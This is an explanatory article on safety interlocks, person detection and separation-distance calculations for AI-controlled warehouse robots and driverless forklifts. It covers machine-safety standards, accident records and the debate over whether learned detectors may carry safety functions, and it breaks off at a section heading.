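# Physical safety interlocks and location verification for AI-controlled robots

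## Why robots run by AI have a separate safety layer

Robots that share a floor with people have equipment to keep them from hurting anyone. This includes safety interlocks, which permit a motion only while a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock may let a robot arm move only while the gate of its enclosure is closed. Location verification uses an independent sensor or another party to check that a robot or person is where a computer has recorded them. AI software, often with learned models, now chooses the routes and movements of many of these robots, some of which weigh several tonnes when loaded. To protect people, engineers rely on a second, much simpler system instead of this software. That system can stop the robot whatever the software commands.

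A large distribution warehouse can hold every main type of machine. Automated guided vehicles follow fixed routes marked by wires or tape on the floor or by reflectors on the walls. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) dates the first of them to the 1950s. Autonomous mobile robots plan their own paths from a map and steer around obstacles. Driverless forklifts carry pallets from the loading dock to the racks. Safety standards group all these vehicles as driverless trucks. Robot arms stand at the ends of conveyors and stack boxes, usually behind a fence. Legged robots, the newest type, carry bins or inspect equipment. Software called a fleet manager assigns jobs, routes and access permissions to the vehicles.

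Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Humanoid robots are still being tested. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik will begin a new round of warehouse trials in 2027 and, if these succeed, intend to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

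### One event in two layers

A robot's task controller is the software that plans its route and actions. The safety layer consists of separate sensors, logic and brakes or drives that can slow or stop the robot regardless of the task controller's commands. An example from the warehouse, with invented but realistic numbers, shows what each one does.

A driverless forklift is carrying a pallet down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second when a worker steps out from between two racks, four metres ahead. A learned model in the task controller classifies the new shape in the truck's camera images as a person and predicts that the person will keep walking to the far side. The planner computes a detour behind the worker and sends new steering and speed commands to the drives. If every estimate is right, the truck loses a second or two, and neither it nor the worker has to stop.

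The safety layer runs at the same time on its own hardware. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps the floor ahead of the truck and checks each measured distance against the boundary of a protective field, an area that an engineer has set in advance for the truck's speed and that here reaches 2.5 metres. If the detour takes the truck clear before the worker's legs come within that boundary, the safety layer does not intervene. If the truck turns too late, the scanner switches off its output signal, which causes a safety controller to disable the drive and apply the brakes. Engineers call this a protective stop. The detour commands still reach the drive but have no effect. Once the field has stayed clear for a set time, the truck may move again, and the planner computes a new path from where it stopped.

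That second chain does not depend on recognising a person, so a fallen carton would have stopped the truck in the same way. It also does not use the truck's destination or the planner's confidence in its detour, so an error in either cannot prevent the stop.

Designers accept such a crude system because they can calculate how often it will fail. A scanner, a safety controller and a brake contain parts with known failure rates, and an engineer can list the ways each part might fail and check which of those failures the system detects by itself. Engineers cannot make such a list for a learned model, whose errors tend to come from scenes unlike its training data and recur whenever a similar scene does. Testing alone is a poor substitute because it takes so long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a test team needs about three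 million hours without a dangerous failure (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁶). That would take about 340 years with one truck running day and night, or one year with 340 trucks, and each time the model was retrained, the earlier hours would become weak evidence about the new version. A technician, by contrast, can check the protective stop in a minute by putting a test object in front of the truck.

Keeping the safety layer separate from the planner matters as much as keeping it simple, because the scanner and brakes should still work if the planner crashes or uses the wrong map. The two layers are never fully independent, since they share a chassis and usually a battery, so designers have to look for single faults that could disable both.

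A safety layer that cannot distinguish a person from a strip of loose wrapping film, however, will stop the truck for both, and every needless stop reduces throughput and gives staff a reason to bypass the device. A scanner that measures in one plane near the floor will also miss someone leaning out of a rack above it, whom a camera and a learned model might well detect. Designers therefore usually use the learned model in addition to the scanner. The model can slow the truck earlier or keep it further from people, and if the model fails, the scanner can still trigger a protective stop. Designers avoid letting the model cancel a stop when it classifies the path as clear.

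The arrangement also assumes that stopping is safe. A machine's safe state is the condition it goes to when something fails. For trucks and most robot arms, that means standing still without power. A humanoid is much harder to make safe because it falls over when it loses power.

### Risk assessment and performance levels

Before choosing any safety device, the designer or site operator does a risk assessment. They list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be, and decide what to do about each one. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, designers should first remove the hazard by changing the machine, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions.

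*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes an example table of risk scores for a mobile robot, based on severity, exposure, likelihood and the chance of avoiding harm. A robot that cannot stop during use scores 3, and the remedy is an emergency stop button. The robot's strength and speed score 4, and the remedy is to slow it down. Obstacles on the ground score 6, and the remedy is to improve the surface and clear the paths. Much of the risk reduction on a real site is this simple and involves no electronics.

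Where the remedy depends on a control system, it becomes a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would immediately increase the risk to people. Examples are stopping the truck when something enters the protective field and holding the arm still while the gate is open. ISO 13849-1 grades such functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Its risk graph, reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, determines the required level by whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. A loaded forklift can kill, and people cross its aisles all day, so the required level is d if a person on foot could get out of the way under some conditions, and e if that is scarcely possible.

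Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by the sensor manufacturer Keyence. The last column converts them into the average time between failures for a machine that runs continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
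| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Older documents call this quantity the probability of dangerous failure per hour. The revised standard renames it the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, a change that has no technical effect, according to the German accident insurers' association DGUV.

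These intervals are long for one truck but much shorter for a fleet. Two hundred forklifts that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 1.2 million hours, so a protective stop at level d could fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between about once in eight years and slightly more than once a year. A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if someone needed it. It leads to harm only if a person steps in front of the truck before anyone, or any self-test, discovers the fault. The rate applies to the whole function from sensor to brake, so the failure rates of the parts are added together.

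A performance level also describes only how reliably a function does what its designer specified. If an engineer sets the protective field half a metre too short, a level-e system will consistently stop the truck too late.

### Which standards cover which machines

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, chiefly arms, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, while ISO 13849 covers the safety-related control systems inside both. An arm mounted on a driverless truck falls partly under ISO 10218 and partly under ISO 3691-4. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes the US counterparts, R15.06 for industrial robots and R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. All of these standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, machinery law sets the basic requirements, and manufacturers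 who follow a standard that the EU has formally listed are presumed to comply. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no regulation specific to robots and applies its general rules on guarding and on isolating machines from power. Its technical manual has a chapter on robots that draws partly on the voluntary standards, but the chapter exists to educate OSHA's staff and "is not a rule", as the law firm Orr & Reno notes in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

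The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the robot application, which includes the tool, workpiece and task program, and the robot cell, which is an application with its safeguards. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) stresses that a cell need not have a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people. Nelson Shea, who chaired the committee and works for a robot manufacturer, presents the revision mainly as making explicit what careful readers had already inferred from the old text, but some of the changes go further. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, and Nelson Shea says every manufacturer has gaps to close before the 2011 edition is withdrawn, probably in spring 2027.

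The new edition also incorporates a formerly separate specification for robots that work alongside people and adds cybersecurity requirements, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two robot classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and a test of the maximum force that robots in the lower class, Class I, can exert.

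### When robots have hurt people

The first robot-related death in the United States happened in an automated parts store at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Ford employee Robert Williams entered the third level of the storage racks on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Other accounts date the death to 25 January. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that the inventory system had a fault and Williams had gone to fetch parts by hand. In both versions, Williams entered a space designed for machines because the automation had a fault. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

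A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, which had built the system, and Litton then settled for less. Litton sought to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had not trained Williams and had let him in while the lockout was off. A lockout keeps a machine from running while someone is inside it. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Litton had settled a case about its own fault and had no express contract requiring Ford to reimburse it. The appeal courts did not decide whether the allegations were true, but the second one points to a weakness in the lockout, which protected a worker only if somebody had switched it on.

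Later deaths happened in a similar way. In 1981 the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it, and in 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, as Posch recounts.

Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for 1992 to 2017 and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 deaths (58.5 per cent), and where the work is described, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. That share is a minimum, because many early records are only a few lines long. It rises to 73 per cent for deaths from 2005 onward, though fuller records may account for much of the rise. The total number of deaths is also uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety*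 cites an earlier federal count of at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, and Layne believes that a limited list of search words missed some cases. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* found a similar pattern in a different set of records, classing over 60 per cent of 303 accident reports as unexpected activation.

Mobile robots account for a minority of the harm in every American record, but their share varies widely. They were involved in 7 of Layne's 41 deaths. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused broken legs and feet. Among the 1,076 Ohio compensation claims that Suresh and colleagues examined, most of them for minor injuries, 5.9 per cent involved mobile robots. The share may be higher in the severe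 injury reports because they are the most recent of the three sets and more mobile robots were at work by then. None of these studies divides its cases by the number of robots or the hours people spent near them, so none can show that mobile robots are safer than robot arms.

The most encouraging figure in this literature is a 51 per cent fall in robot-related claims in Ohio over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped. That is plausible, but Ohio also lost many factory jobs in the period. Here too, the data contain no count of robots, so they can't show whether claims per robot fell.

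The accidents with mobile robots resemble the older ones with robot arms. One worker in Layne's review was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. An Ohio worker reached under a guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over his hand. A protective field in front of a truck does little for a person who is already touching it. Workers in that position need a way to cut the power and keep it off until they have finished.

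## How a robot detects people

Most safety sensors respond to pressure on a rubber strip, a blocked beam of light or an echo from a nearby surface, and do not distinguish people from objects. Engineers position them so that it is difficult for a person to reach the hazard without triggering one, but a sensor will miss anyone who does not produce the signal it measures. Designers also have to plan for broken sensors, because some kinds stop the machine when they fail and others give the same output as they would for an empty aisle.

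Personnel detection is the safety-rated means by which a driverless truck senses a person in its path. ISO 3691-4 requires it to meet performance level d, a reliability grade, according to *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The truck must stop before any rigid part of the truck or its load touches a stationary person. An older European standard, EN 1525, required only a signal that would let the brakes stop the truck, and set no reliability grade for it. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 excludes people who walk up to a truck or step sideways into its path, like the worker in the earlier example who steps out from between two racks. A truck can therefore comply with the standard and still hit someone who appears too close to it.

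### Bumpers and light curtains

A contact bumper is a strip of foam or rubber with electrical contacts inside. A constant current flows through the strip, and the safety controller stops the truck if pressure changes the current or a cut cable interrupts it. The foam must be deep enough for the truck to stop before anything rigid reaches the person. A truck that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 4.5 centimetres to stop from 0.3 metres per second but 1.1 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second (v² ÷ 2a), not counting its reaction time. Bumpers therefore suit slow vehicles or serve as a backup on faster ones. They do not detect anything that passes above or beside the strip.

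A light curtain consists of a column of infrared transmitters facing a column of receivers, usually across an opening such as the one where a conveyor enters a robot cell. Blocking any beam switches off the curtain's output signal and stops the machine. A dead transmitter has the same effect as a blocked beam, so many faults lead to a stop, but some do not. A shiny surface nearby can reflect light around a person's arm and into the receiver, so the beams must not spread too widely. Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* gives a limit of 5 degrees to either side for type 2 curtains, which test themselves only periodically. They can lose their protective function between tests, and designers may claim no more than level c for them.

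The spacing of the beams determines how far someone can reach through the curtain before it responds. According to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a device that reliably detects 55-millimetre objects will typically respond to the upper arm, when the hand and forearm may already extend 388 millimetres past it. If the device reliably detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, the designer has to assume that a whole outstretched arm of 850 millimetres gets through, and must place the curtain further from the hazard. Someone who has walked through the curtain and is standing beside the robot no longer blocks a beam, so the cell also needs a sensor inside, or a restart button placed where the operator can see the whole cell.

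### Laser scanners

A safety laser scanner measures distance by time of flight. It sends out a short pulse of infrared light, times how long the reflection takes to return, and multiplies that time by half the speed of light. Light reflected from an object 2.5 metres away returns after about 17 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond would shift the measured distance by 15 centimetres. A rotating mirror spreads the pulses into a flat fan that covers the protective field.

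The pulses move apart as they travel. If they leave the scanner half a degree apart, the gap between them is 2.2 centimetres at 2.5 metres and 8.7 centimetres at 10 metres, where a shin could fit between two of them. Manufacturers therefore specify the smallest object that a scanner can detect and the range at which it can detect it. IEC (2008), an earlier edition of the international scanner standard, covered sizes from 30 to 200 millimetres. The scanner also takes time to respond. If the mirror turns once every 40 milliseconds and the scanner waits for two matching scans, so that a speck of dust does not stop the truck, the response takes about 80 milliseconds. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 12 centimetres in that time.

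Dark clothing reflects very little light, so technicians test scanners on almost black targets. *Safety Scanner calibration*, a page by the target supplier Acktar, gives a required reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. A scanner also has to monitor itself more closely than a light curtain does, because a missing reflection normally means open floor. Safety-rated models check their window for dirt and regularly measure a reference target inside the housing.

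Many of the remaining errors come from users. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) examines trucks in narrow aisles and vehicles docking with fixed transfer stations. Users often ignored the extra distance that manufacturers specify to allow for measurement error, which leaves an unprotected strip along the edge of the field. When users draw a field too close to a wall, the scanner occasionally detects the wall and stops the truck unnecessarily.

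### What a flat scan misses

A truck's scanner usually covers a single horizontal plane near the floor and detects the ankles of anyone standing in the path. The 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, limits the height of a detection field to 200 millimetres if the field only has to detect a whole body entering. It allows 300 millimetres, the old limit, only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough. DGUV reports tests that support the change. Of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, 41 could crawl under a field 300 millimetres above the floor. At 250 millimetres, 30 of 41 succeeded, and at 200 millimetres only one did.

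A scanning plane 30 centimetres above the floor may also pass entirely over a person lying down, since much of the body is then less than 20 centimetres high. *Abschnitt 5.5* of the German workplace guidance requires installers to adjust a scanner so that it detects people standing or lying in the field. Lowering the plane helps, but a low scanner may detect the floor when a truck pitches forward under braking, because a tilt of one degree moves the plane by 10 centimetres at a distance of six metres.

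Raised forks and overhanging loads travel above the sensing plane. A standing person's ankles will normally enter the detection field before the forks or load arrive, provided the engineer measured the field from the tip of the forks or the edge of the load, not from the chassis. The sensor misses people on a ladder or rack, people who lean in while their feet are to one side of the field, and anyone already under the forks but outside the field.

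That last position probably contributed to the death of a dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in December 2015, according to preliminary findings by Washington State investigators in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*. A driverless forklift had stopped, apparently because a strip of torn pallet wrap was hanging in its detection field. The investigators believe that the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the field, to pull the strip away. With the field clear, the truck resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop first, but other employees said that plastic strips often set off the alarms, and people learn to fix such routine faults quickly. Layne's review of robot-related deaths appears to include the same case.

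A non-fatal accident on 12 June 2021 also involved forks. A worker was attending to an automated guided vehicle when a second one struck him with its forks and broke his leg, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which relies on an OSHA document. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* reproduces an injury report that appears to describe the same accident, at a plant in Grandview, Missouri, and adds that the first vehicle had stalled. Neither record gives the cause, the height of the forks or the condition of the second vehicle's sensors, so it is unclear from them whether a blind spot played a part.

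Designers can add a scanner higher up, or tilt one to sweep the space in front of the forks. The load may then block the beam or trigger the stop, which is one reason to measure in three dimensions.

### 3D cameras and radar

A 3D camera measures the distance to every point in its image, either by timing light or by comparing the views from two lenses, so it can guard a volume instead of a plane. In an example from DGUV, a camera above a robot arm monitors a cylinder around the arm and a cone that reaches from the top of the cylinder to the camera. The cone is necessary because anything that enters it blocks the camera's view of the space below. The cylinder has to stop above the floor, since measurement errors would otherwise make the floor count as an obstacle. This leaves a gap that someone might crawl through. The camera may also need part or all of a limb to be inside the volume before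 it responds reliably.

ISO 13855 mentions such devices without specifying how to position them, and there is little practical experience with them. In a mixed-reality test that DGUV describes, 20 people worked beside a virtual robot surrounded by an invisible zone. On a real site, the robot would stop each time someone entered the zone. People strayed into a box-shaped zone more often than into a spherical one, mainly at its edges. Floor markings did not help much, apparently because people could not judge from them where the zone was at shoulder height.

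Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and movement of whatever reflects them. It works in darkness, dust and steam, where a camera can fail. Its angular resolution is coarse, and steel racks produce multiple reflections that may look like extra objects or hide a real one. A person standing still is hard to distinguish from the background, but some safety radars can do so by detecting the slight movements of breathing.

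### Tags that workers wear

A radio tag lets a robot detect a person around a corner or behind a stack of pallets. The robot responds to the tag's signal, not to the person's body.

Amazon's Robotic Tech Vest, a pair of braces attached to an electronic belt, works this way. Amazon introduced it at more than 25 sites, mostly during 2018, for workers who enter the robots' floor to fix a machine or pick up a fallen item, according to TechCrunch. Workers previously marked the grid cells where they would be, so that traffic planning software could route robots around them. With the vest, robots detect the wearer from further away and change their routes, and nobody has to mark cells. A robotics technician quoted by Amazon describes activating an "access path" on the vest before walking out. Robots then slow down or take another route, and they stop if they come too close.

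Workers who marked cells by hand had to choose the right ones and stay within them. The vest removes both errors, but someone still has to put it on and activate it. At the technician's site, about 25 to 30 people per shift wear one. A visitor or a colleague who runs in to help without a vest sends no signal, so the robots receive the same input as when the floor is empty. A system can reduce this risk by expecting regular signals from every vest on the floor and stopping the robots if one stops transmitting, but this doesn't protect a person who never had a vest.

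For this reason, a tag can only supplement sensors that detect anyone, with or without a tag. Brad Porter, then a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch that the company also uses physical barriers and systems on board the robots. He called the vest a huge success and cited more than one million activations. The activations show that workers use the vest, but not how many collisions it prevented or how often someone entered the floor without one.

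### Learned detectors

A learned detector is a neural network that engineers train on labelled images or 3D scans until it can mark people or obstacles in new ones. It might detect a man kneeling under a forklift's forks and ignore a harmless strip of plastic, but it is hard to prove how often it will fail.

A performance level depends mainly on the failure rates of parts, but a neural network can miss a person even when every part works. Counting its errors on test images isn't enough to determine how often it will miss people in use, because errors in consecutive images may not be independent. Suppose a network misses a person in one image out of 1,000, and a truck can stop in time if the network detects the person in any of five consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the person in all five once in 10¹⁵ encounters. If the five images are so alike that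 a miss in one means a miss in all, this will happen once in 1,000 encounters. For a truck that meets 60 people an hour, the rate of missed people is therefore between 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 6 × 10⁻² per hour. The lower rate is far better than level e requires, but the higher rate, about one missed person every 17 hours, is much too high even for level a.

Ordinary sensors can also miss things while working properly, and standards writers treat this separately from hardware failure. A specification for safety-related sensors from BSI, the British standards body, links its performance classes to existing reliability grades and emphasizes dependable detection. Engineers know roughly what target is hardest for a laser scanner to detect, a thin, nearly black cylinder at maximum range, and can test with one, but nobody knows in advance which combination of person, posture and background will be hardest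 for a neural network.

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who all work for the robot maker Neuromeka, tried a learned safety monitor on a live production line for electric motors in the company's factory, as described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. An unfenced two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables while workers loaded parts and collected finished motors. A 3D laser scanner at one corner of the workstation measured the surroundings. Software divided the space into cells 5 centimetres across and marked those the robot filled. Ten times a second, a neural network then estimated which cells contained an obstacle, including cells hidden from the scanner. If obstacles filled more than 0.1 per cent of a stop zone over the worktable, the robot stopped. If they filled more than 0.1 per cent of an outer zone, which extended 30 to 60 centimetres beyond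 the table, the robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed.

Kim and colleagues trained the network mainly in simulation, with boxes of random size moving around a model of the workstation in place of people. After this training alone, the network tended to detect obstacles in empty space because the simulation lacked details such as loose cables and tubing. They therefore added about seven minutes of real scans with nobody present, all labelled as empty. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could also make the network miss a hand that resembles a cable, and only tests with people would reveal this.

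The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. From recordings of ten motors, the team estimated that the monitor added 9 per cent to production time compared with running without safety stops. A conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table, added 23 per cent. This comparison measures lost production, not how often the monitor misses a person, and five hours is far too short to establish a rate of dangerous failures. From the dimensions Kim and colleagues give, the stop zone contains about 8,900 cells, so the robot stops only when an obstacle fills nine of them, or slightly more than a litre. A hand and forearm would probably be enough, but fingertips would not. The robot's low speed and its own collision detection give some further protection. The team describes the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

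Engineers can supplement a learned detector with an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks whether the current input resembles the training data. In one common method, a neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The monitor stores the lists for many normal images, then compares each new image's list with the closest stored one and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues use this method for a less critical job, checking that the right cables are in the holder, and report a detection rate of 96.7 per cent over 60 trials.

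NVIDIA's safety software for site cameras includes a monitor for unfamiliar images, along with checks for blocked lenses and lost connections. If the lights dim, for example, the monitor raises an alarm and the system returns to a safe operating state. Setting the alarm threshold requires a compromise between stopping work for every odd shadow and letting strange scenes through. A network can also miss a person in a familiar scene, which this kind of monitor would not detect.

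Standards for such systems are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Where those standards fall short, developers should identify the properties they have to demonstrate, such as robustness to changed inputs, and find methods for doing so. For some components, no adequate methods exist yet. The report also distinguishes AI that makes a safety decision from AI that cannot affect one, and it describes designs in which a simpler, conventional component supervises the AI. A draft specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

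### Whether AI may carry a safety function

NVIDIA argues that conventional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages for unstructured spaces, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". The company sells the computers and software for it, and also leads the group drafting TS 22440. Its main example is a driverless forklift inside a lorry trailer, where the forklift's sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles and slow it to a crawl. This shows that conventional sensors can slow work in a tight space, but not that they fail to protect people there. NVIDIA proposes letting site cameras mute the forklift's own sensors while the loading area is empty. Simple logic on a separate processor makes the final decision, and TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. The separate hardware guards against software crashes and electrical faults, but if the camera software misses a person,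 the logic receives the wrong information and mutes the sensors anyway.

Agility Robotics, a partner of NVIDIA, makes the humanoid robot Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, the company openly acknowledges its commercial interest in safety, since each advance opens a larger market. Every Digit it has deployed so far works behind barriers, and its next model will use an NVIDIA computer to detect people so that the robot can work without barriers. The company wants TS 22440 to reflect two principles. Developers should measure how well an AI safety component performs, including how well it detects its own failures, and they should keep monitoring it after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. This position is more careful than NVIDIA's because it accepts that developers must justify the AI's role with measurements. Monitoring a deployed detector is difficult, however, because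 a detector that misses someone records an empty scene, so the operator needs another sensor or a human reviewer to discover the miss.

Michael Bearman takes the opposite view in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), arguing that nobody can fully predict how an AI system will behave in unusual situations and that a safety layer must follow defined logic that engineers can verify. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale. Vecna sells warehouse robots and may gain if buyers come to distrust rivals that rely on AI for safety. His argument about unpredictability is strong, and it raises the same problem as not knowing which target a network finds hardest to detect. His comparison with chatbots that invent facts is weaker, since engineers can at least count a detector's misses on labelled images.

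Bearman also insists that the safety layer must work when the navigation software fails. This is right, but it does not rule out AI, because a learned detector could run on its own sensors and computer, separately from the navigation. Bearman writes that in 2018 a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, though TechCrunch, writing soon afterwards, was less certain that a robot was involved. Bearman blames a safety system that had never accounted for the robot's load, and recommends a risk assessment at each site. This example partly weakens his argument, because fixed logic covers only the hazards that somebody thought of.

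The dispute matters most where a learned detector can mute the scanner or replace a fence, because a miss may then leave a person with no protection. Bearman advises buyers to ask vendors what happens when the AI is wrong or unavailable. If the detector can remove other protection, the vendor needs to show how often it misses people in conditions like those at the buyer's site. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Agility Robotics' includes this figure.

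## How speed and distance are matched

After a sensor detects someone, the machine needs time to stop, and the person may keep moving towards it. The separation distance is the minimum gap between person and hazard that lets the machine stop before contact. Engineers calculate it from the speeds of the person and the machine, the delay before the brakes act and the rate of braking, then add allowances for limbs that get past the sensor and for measurement errors.

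### A person approaching a fixed machine

The general standard for this calculation is ISO 13855. It developed from a European standard of 1998, EN 999, and its third edition came out in November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the sensor manufacturer's standards manager. The German version, which DGUV uses, carries the year 2025. The previous edition gave the formula as

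S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance. K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand. T is the time from the sensor's response until the dangerous movement has stopped. C is how far a part of the body can travel past the sensor before the sensor responds.

The third edition replaces C with two terms, one for reach and one, called Z, for the sensor and the application. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, also explains how to obtain T. An engineer can either use the longest of ten measured stopping times or add up the response time of the safety controls, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. If the reaching speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate with the walking speed, but the distance must still be at least 500.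 Without the allowances, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 600 millimetres at reaching speed and 480 at walking speed, so the minimum distance is 500.

The allowances can exceed the distance that the person walks. DGUV gives the example of a 3D camera guarding a robot arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop, during which a person walks 480 millimetres. If the camera reliably detects objects of 55 millimetres, the engineer adds 388 millimetres for the reach of a hand and forearm, 50 for error in the measured position and 55 because the limb may have to be fully inside the field before the camera responds. The total is 973 millimetres. If the camera can only detect objects of at least 70 millimetres, the engineer must allow for the reach of a whole arm, and the total rises to 1,450. Raising that minimum to 200 millimetres increases the total only slightly more, to 1,580. A better sensor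 therefore saves a lot of floor space only if it can detect an arm.

The speeds in the standard come partly from old studies of people feeding presses and similar machines. Walking and hand speeds measured in DGUV's mixed-reality test with 20 people supported both values, but the values are not upper limits on how fast people can move. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard, excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over.

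### When the machine moves too

A truck keeps travelling while its scanner and controller respond, and then while it brakes. The person can walk during both periods. If the truck's speed is v, its response time t and its braking rate a, it needs v ÷ a seconds to brake to a standstill. The separation distance is then

S = K × (t + v ÷ a) + v × t + v² ÷ 2a + allowances

The first term is the distance the person walks, the second is the distance the truck covers before the brakes act, and the third is the braking distance.

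Suppose a truck travels at 1.6 metres per second, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared. It covers 0.32 metres before braking and 1.28 metres while braking, so it needs 1.60 metres to stop for a stationary person. Stopping takes 1.8 seconds, and someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.88 metres in that time. This raises the required distance to 4.48 metres before any allowances. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

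| Truck speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | Distance for a stationary person (m) | Distance for a person walking towards the truck (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 2.08 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.60 | 4.48 |

Halving the robot's speed from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second cuts the distance it must keep from a stationary person by 70 per cent, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. The distance for an approaching person falls by only 54 per cent, because most of it allows for the person's walking.

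Several allowances in Z are specific to vehicles. One covers brakes that weaken with use. If the truck in the example could brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it would need 1.92 metres for a stationary person and 5.44 metres for an approaching one, almost a metre more than before. Another covers trucks with little floor clearance, which can reach a person's toes before the scanner's field reaches the shin. Engineers also allow for errors in the truck's measured position and for reflectors near the scanner that distort its readings.

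The 2024 edition includes a calculation for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown. Pilz gives it as the fixed-machine formula plus a term for the movement of the hazard:

S_M = v₀ × T − (d ÷ 2) × t_m² + (a ÷ 2) × t_s²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed when the sensor responds, T is the whole stopping time, d is the braking rate, t_m is the braking time and t_s is the response time of the safety controls. Now a stands for acceleration, since a truck may still be speeding up when someone enters the field. With no acceleration, the truck in the example gets S_M = 1.6 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.60 metres, and adding the person's 2.88 metres again gives 4.48 metres. An accelerating truck also starts braking at a higher speed than v₀, and the formula as Pilz prints it has no term for this. At an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the omission makes the distance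 17 centimetres too short. Using the truck's top speed for v₀ avoids the problem.

### The approaching person and the truck standard

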